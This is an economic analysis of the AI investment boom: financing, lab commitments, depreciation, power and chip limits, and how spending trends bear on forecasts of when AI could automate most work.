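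Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, studied private credit, the loans that investment funds make directly to companies. Their paper, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), found that these funds had lent AI companies more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing a decade earlier. The funds charged AI companies an interest margin of 6.2 percentage points, against 6.1 for other borrowers. So lenders treated AI companies as ordinary risks, while shareholders paid prices that assumed outsized profits. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that either the lenders underestimate the risk or the shareholders overestimate the profits. Both groups could be right, however, because lenders are concerned only with default and don't share in exceptional profits. In January, the economists considered the risks to financial stability moderate, but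 most of this year's borrowing came later.

### The labs' promises and circular deals

Hyperscalers defend their spending by pointing to signed orders. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle have contracts for $2.5 trillion of future revenue. But Anthropic and OpenAI account for 40% of it, or about $1 trillion, according to S&P figures in 金融界, and that portion depends on the two labs' ability to pay.

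Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895 billion equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Spread evenly over ten years, the $895 billion would come to about $90 billion a year, compared with $68 billion of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue doubled once more, it would cover those payments and leave some money for other costs.

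Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a lab buying compute in expectation of very fast growth can go bankrupt if the growth arrives just a year late. Buying too little is costly too. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which costs "significantly more" than compute under long contracts.

The labs can also sell shares. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion for its stock-market debut, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At those valuations, selling 5% of either company would raise more than $60 billion. If investors lost confidence, this funding could quickly disappear when the labs needed it most.

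Some AI spending is funded by the suppliers that receive it. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid anything.

Financing a customer works well if the customer later finds paying users, but otherwise the supplier loses both its investment and future sales. Circular deals therefore make chip and cloud sales a poor measure of demand. The labs' own revenue is a better measure because it comes mainly from people and businesses using their models.

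### Tighter credit and two conflicting forecasts

Credit has tightened most for neoclouds, smaller companies that borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. In October, shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell sharply and the cost of insuring its debt against default surged, as Ma (2026) reports in *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*. Bond yields had reached their highest level in more than 20 years, and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates.

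Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, expected higher rates to threaten the more speculative projects, but he did not take CoreWeave's troubles as a sign that the whole boom was ending. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said its orders were more than enough to support its debt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said CoreWeave's borrowing costs were falling, but Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and sells it chips.

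In November the research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of 2030 world spending on AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) by 40%, to $923 billion. Its main reasons were slower growth in the labs' recurring revenue and scarcer finance, especially for projects without a hyperscaler's backing, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). About two weeks later, S&P reported that the five hyperscalers' expected capex for 2026–2030 had risen from $5.3 trillion in August to $5.8 trillion.

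Both could be right if hyperscalers keep building while weaker companies lose access to credit. The evidence for a revenue slowdown is mixed. The two labs' combined revenue grew about 75% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, but the dollar increase rose from $7.9 billion to $8.7 billion.

The two forecasts are also closer as shares of world output, and both are now below 2%. If accelerators are half the cost of a data centre, as Cahn assumes, SemiAnalysis's figure implies about $1.8 trillion of investment in 2030, or 1.4% of world output, down from 2.3% before the cut. The S&P total leaves an average of about $1.25 trillion a year for 2027–2030, or 1%.

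### How long the chips keep earning

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of overstating how long their servers last. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

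Suppose a company buys $60 billion of servers, which bring in $25 billion a year after running costs. If it spreads their cost over six years, depreciation is $10 billion a year and profit is $15 billion a year. If it spreads the cost over three years, depreciation is $20 billion a year and profit is only $5 billion a year. The cash is the same either way. But if the servers stop earning after three years, a company using the six-year schedule will have reported $45 billion of profit and will then have to write off the remaining $30 billion of their cost, which brings its total profit down to $15 billion.

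Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally last six years. Amazon shortened its estimate for some equipment from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of technological development, particularly in AI. Amazon's change supports Burry's view that the equipment has a shorter useful life, but not one as short as three years.

Nvidia replied that customers were still using its 2020 chips heavily. Intrator said that a customer took a batch of CoreWeave's H100 chips, which were introduced in 2022, at 95% of the original price after a contract for them ended. Both companies benefit if people believe chips last, but the high price Anthropic paid for short-term compute this summer suggests that usable chips of any age were scarce.

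The chip shortage may not last. In 2024, Cahn noted that Nvidia's next chip would perform 2.5 times as well as the H100 and cost 25% more. Anyone who could freely buy the new chip would then pay at most half the H100's original price for an old one, even before counting electricity. Old chips hold their value while new ones are hard to get, so a fall in demand would reduce both the rent that chips earn and the number of years they are worth running. It would also weaken loans secured by the chips.

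### Whether customers get their money's worth

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from MIT researchers, is the most quoted evidence against AI's usefulness to business. It found that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, based on interviews at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 managers and a review of public projects. It also found that employees at most companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, a benefit that wouldn't show up in the results of official projects. The report came before most of the growth in coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision.

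Customers have since spent much more. Large American companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, in the third quarter of 2026 as they did a year earlier. The number of customers paying by use for Microsoft's Copilot assistant rose more than 75% in one quarter. These figures suggest that buyers find the services valuable, but don't measure how valuable. Meta calculates that advertisers who followed its AI assistant's advice got nearly 5% more sales or other results at the same cost per result, but those advertisers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

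Sceptics argue more convincingly that AI costs too much than that it is useless. Jim Covello, the head of stock research at Goldman Sachs, asked in 2024 what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. His doubts about its ability to do complex work now look wrong, but his question about cost remains open. The technology writer Ed Zitron argues that the labs' business doesn't work because serving customers costs too much. In the podcast *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (2026), the investor Paul Kedrosky compares the boom to railways and fibre optics, which changed the world but still lost many investors their money. Its host, Derek Thompson, used to agree but now has doubts because revenue and the use of AI agents have grown so fast.

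Competition could produce the outcome Kedrosky fears if it pushes the price of computing power down to little more than running costs, as Cahn expected. Price cuts and discounts, an early sign of this, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though higher usage added far more than that.

Defenders of the spending say demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft says it cannot meet all its customers' demand, and Google has started renting computing capacity from other companies. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% from a year earlier, the sixth quarter in a row in which growth sped up, and the unit's operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors "We can fund this plan" and expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

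In October 2025, Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimated that AI's productivity gains could be worth $8 trillion in today's money to American companies, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. The central figure is not much more than the $5.8 trillion that analysts expect the five hyperscalers to spend by 2030, and the companies that use AI may keep more of the gain than those that build it.

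### What share the money could support

The four hyperscalers' operating cash flow would reach about $1.6 trillion in 2030 if it grew from its third-quarter level at Epoch AI's figure of 23% a year. The table subtracts that amount from the investment needed for each threshold. The last column applies Cahn's rule that chips and data centres must earn twice their cost, so if investment stayed constant, yearly revenue would eventually have to be double yearly investment.

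| Share of world output in 2030 | Investment | Left for others to finance | Eventual yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $5.3 trillion |
| 5% | $6.7 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $13.4 trillion |
| 10% | $13.4 trillion | $11.8 trillion | $26.7 trillion |

The Bank of England's figures imply that investment-grade companies of all kinds will issue about $3.8 trillion of bonds in 2026. If AI investment reached 2% of world GDP, the funding gap would be more than a quarter of that amount, and bonds, new stock and other companies' cash could plausibly fill it. At 5%, the gap would exceed the full $3.8 trillion. Faster growth in AI revenue would shrink the gap by raising the hyperscalers' cash flow, so reaching the higher shares depends much more on how much customers spend on AI than on credit.

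If AI investment reached 10% of world GDP, customers would eventually have to pay about half as much for AI as all the world's workers earn today. They would be unlikely to pay that much unless AI were already doing a large part of the world's work, or about to. Investors could spend the money before then only if they were confident enough of that outcome to wait years for the revenue.

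## Checking physical limits and whether automation comes first

Companies that can raise the money still have to turn it into working data centres, which takes electricity, grid connections, chips and time.

### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November that the world's data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, twice what they use now. The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which starts from policies that governments have adopted or announced, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). A slightly lower IEA projection of 950 terawatt-hours, in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, is only about 3% of world electricity demand.

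The new demand is hard to meet because it comes in a few places at once. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI sites would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak.

Forecasts for the United States vary widely. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), from the power industry research institute EPRI, projects that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) gives 11.8%, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. EPRI's range amounts to 380 to 790 terawatt-hours. The top of that range is hard to reconcile with the IEA's world total, because data centres outside the US would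 have to use less than they do now.

Much of the spread depends on how many planned projects get built. EPRI reaches 9% by assuming that developers finish most of the sites under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. For 13%, it assumes that they finish all the sites under construction, three-quarters of those in advanced planning and a tenth of those in early planning.

Some developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. The IEA's satellite tracking suggests that only about a fifth of such projects in the United States have begun clearing land or building. To keep a data centre running reliably, these projects need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. Gas turbines are also scarce after orders rose 70% in 2025.

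The largest sites have kept growing despite all this. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024 and that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

### How much power each share would need

Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis, give cost assumptions that make it possible to convert dollars into gigawatts. An AI chip with its share of the server costs $80,500 and draws 3,000 watts, or $26.8 billion per gigawatt. The data centre adds $15 billion per gigawatt. New power supply costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, and a site needs 20% more power than its computers draw, mainly for cooling. In billions of dollars, a gigawatt of computing therefore costs

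26.8 + 15 + (1.2 × 2.5) = 44.8

The table applies this to investment in 2030, assuming first that all of it pays for new sites and then that half of it replaces old chips in existing sites.

| Share of world output in 2030 | Investment | New power needed that year | If half is replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2.7 trillion | about 70 GW | about 35 GW |
| 5% | $6.7 trillion | about 180 GW | about 90 GW |
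| 10% | $13.4 trillion | about 360 GW | about 180 GW |

The IEA's projected growth to 2030 is equivalent to about 59 gigawatts of constant power use, added over five years. AI investment at 2% of world GDP might need more than half of that in one year, and at 5% it would need more than all of it. The comparison is rough because data centres don't always draw their full capacity. The world can also build power plants much faster than this when necessary. The International Renewable Energy Agency counted 585 gigawatts of new renewable capacity in 2024, though solar and wind farms produce well below their capacity on average, and are often far from where developers want to build data centres.

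The IEA expects data-centre investment to total about $4 trillion by 2030, after $565 billion in 2025. That averages $800 billion a year, well under 1% of world output. Bank of America expects more, with spending rising from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026). On that path, companies would spend the IEA's $4 trillion by the end of 2028. The two forecasts may count different things, but they also differ on how much the bottlenecks will limit investment.

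### Shortages can raise spending

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The IEA expects the current shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Soto and colleagues note that two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supply about 70% of the world's DRAM, the type of memory used in these stacks. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA's November outlook also lists a shortage of chip packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit.

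A shortage limits how much compute companies can buy, but it can increase what they pay. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes. Shipments are expected to grow 36%, which would raise revenue to only about $650 billion if revenue per server stayed at its 2026 level. The other $270 billion, about 0.2% of world output, comes from a 41% rise in revenue per server, which reflects larger systems and more expensive parts.

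AI's share of world output could therefore pass 2% partly because component prices rise. It could also fall when shortages ease, even as the amount of compute keeps growing.

Delays mostly move spending to a later year. Microsoft, for example, trimmed its 2026 guidance because suppliers were late. Lee and Greenbaum think that bottlenecks normally slow the buildout without shrinking it. But if too many projects stall at once, investors may start to doubt the demand and cut their plans. In May, Lee and Greenbaum judged that conditions were closer to the normal case, but not by much.

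### What cheaper AI does to spending

In January 2025, investors worried instead that good AI had become so cheap that companies might not need so many chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had released a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's at a much lower price, and had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day.

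When AI gets cheaper, total spending on it rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Suppose customers buy 100 million tasks at $1 each, and the price then drops to 10 cents. If they buy five times as many tasks, spending falls from $100 million to $50 million. If they buy 20 times as many, it rises to $200 million. The second case is an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

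So far, AI has followed the second case. The five hyperscalers' capex rose 69% in 2025, the year of the DeepSeek shock, and is on course to double in 2026. AI-focused data centres also used 50% more electricity in 2025, even though the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the data centres would have done at least 15 times as many tasks as in 2024. But users also moved to tasks such as video generation and agentic work, which can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

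AI spending may not keep rising. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so spending keeps rising only if customers find new uses fast enough to offset the fall. Lee and Greenbaum think cheaper chips could begin to reduce spending if extra compute brings smaller gains or if companies worry more about their margins.

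### What governments can change

Governments influence how fast builders get permits and power, how much public money they receive and which chips they can buy. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer federal land for them. The order does less to shorten the wait for grid connections, which depends mostly on utilities, grid operators and state regulators. The IEA suggests connecting data centres sooner if they agree to cut their power use when the grid is strained.

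Gulf states can offer money, land and energy together. In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 plans a 5-gigawatt AI campus, equal to a tenth of the total capacity of the large AI sites the IEA counts. The project depends on US licences to export Nvidia's chips and on security in a region at war. The IEA notes that data centres in conflict zones have already been attacked.

China has plenty of power but lacks the best chips, largely because of American export controls. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some Chinese local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for data centres that used domestic chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

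Chinese companies' spending plans have also been much smaller. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years. The five American hyperscalers now spend that much in less than a month. The Financial Times reported last December that ByteDance planned to spend about $23 billion in 2026.

A month after Alibaba's announcement, its chairman, Joe Tsai, said he saw "the beginning of some kind of bubble" in American data-centre construction because companies were building ahead of demand. Later that year, Alibaba's chief executive said the company would spend more than it had promised. Tsai's warning was at least early, since American spending has grown enormously and the big cloud companies still report more demand than they can meet. The warning is weak evidence about 2028, but it suggests that Chinese companies may not follow if American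 ones push AI investment to a much larger share of world GDP.

### What happens to compute if spending levels off

The growth in the amount of compute that companies buy each year is the growth in spending multiplied by the growth in compute per dollar. Forecasters often assume that compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold a year. With spending growing 1.7-fold, as it has recently, purchases of compute grow

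1.7 × 1.4 = 2.4-fold a year

If spending only keeps pace with world output, at 5% a year, they grow 1.05 × 1.4, or about 1.5-fold.

More recent data suggest that 1.4 is slightly high for the yearly growth factor of compute per dollar. Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, while the record power capacity grows 2.3-fold. Compute per watt therefore grows about 1.4-fold a year, and compute per dollar would grow as fast if the cost per watt stayed the same. But Lee and Greenbaum report that data centres which once cost about $10 million per megawatt now increasingly cost $15–20 million, and memory prices have risen too. If the full cost per megawatt rises by 10% a year, compute per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, the same rate Epoch AI estimated for chips alone in 2024.

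| Spending growth | Growth in compute purchases at 1.4 | At 1.3 | Years to grow tenfold at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% a year | 2.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 2.9 |
| 5% a year | 1.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 7.4 |

AI spending can't grow faster than the economy forever. This is the basis for the argument that AI progress will slow sharply if it doesn't lead to full automation by about 2030, which Aschenbrenner summed up in 2024 as "this decade or bust".

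*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower compute growth would delay AI that can complete longer tasks, where a task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Under OpenAI's own projections of its compute, AI that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the past trend implied. The model assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as growing compute allows, and that AI cannot speed up its own development without more hardware.

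The leading labs could also keep increasing their compute for a while after total spending levels off. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they took over all the rest, their compute would grow three- to fivefold, which is up to two years of growth at the recent rate.

### How much developers are willing to spend

Older timeline models relied on guesses about how much spending would grow. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried to forecast when training a transformative AI system would become affordable. Cotra assumed that developers would pay $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025, and that this amount would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

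AI investment across the industry is $1 trillion in 2026, about three times Cotra's limit of 1% of US GDP. Hyperscaler capex has grown 71% a year since 2023, compared with the 41% Cotra assumed. But Cotra's limit applied to a single training run, and some of the best models cost much less than that to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour could do 10^26 operations for about $140 million, roughly a tenth of Cotra's figure for 2026. Much of the industry's compute goes to serving customers and running experiments instead.

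In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy, investment responds to AI progress. Once AI can do enough work to impress investors, they "wake up" and spending grows faster until it meets a limit. The fivefold rise in hyperscaler capex since 2023 fits that mechanism better than it fits a steady doubling every two years, but it doesn't show where the limit is.

### Whether algorithms can replace spending

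Kaplan's post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is important evidence against the 2030 argument. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms, rather than more compute, have produced most of the recent growth in capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) had estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

At that rate, effective compute grows 13-fold a year while spending is booming (2.2 × 6) and eightfold a year after spending levels off (1.37 × 6). A thousandfold gain would take 2.7 years during the boom and 3.3 years after it, a delay of seven months. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the same gain takes 6.8 years after spending levels off, a delay of about four years.

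Which of these is closer depends on how much algorithmic research relies on compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. But a lab whose compute stopped growing would still have a lot of it, and AI may help the lab find better ideas.

There is evidence that AI is already helping with research. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. The finding covers only one company and the kind of task that is easiest to measure, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

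Days later the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier. Every forecaster in the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is speeding up research at one lab, so the forecast adds less to METR's finding than independent evidence would.

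Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and combining the results might hold back millions of virtual researchers.

### Three possible orders

**Investment reaches a large share first.** If spending keeps growing 70% a year, it passes 5% of world output in 2030. Power companies and chipmakers would have to expand far faster than the IEA expects, or prices would have to rise a lot. AI would also have to improve fast enough to keep investors paying but slowly enough that full automation is still years away. Investment comes first in GATE because the model assumes a planner who knows that automation is coming.

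**Full automation could arrive while the share is still small.** If the AI Futures Project is right, AI could beat experts at almost everything by the end of 2027, when Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to be 1.3% of world output. Physical work would probably take longer to automate because it also needs capable robots.

There would also be too few chips to use such AI everywhere at once. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at a time, or billions using efficient open models. Running around the clock, the frontier agents would work as many hours as about 140–720 million full-time workers, compared with more than 3 billion workers worldwide. Owners of such AI would have a strong reason to build more data centres, so the largest investment boom might come after full automation.

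**Investment stalls and automation is delayed.** Credit could tighten, customers could stop finding new uses for AI, or investors could lose patience because too many data centers are waiting for power. AI investment would then level off or fall as a share of world output, perhaps near 1% or 2%. The delay might be less than a year if algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, but several years if those improvements depend on ever more compute. A stall in spending is therefore much weaker evidence of a long delay than if compute had driven most of the recent progress.
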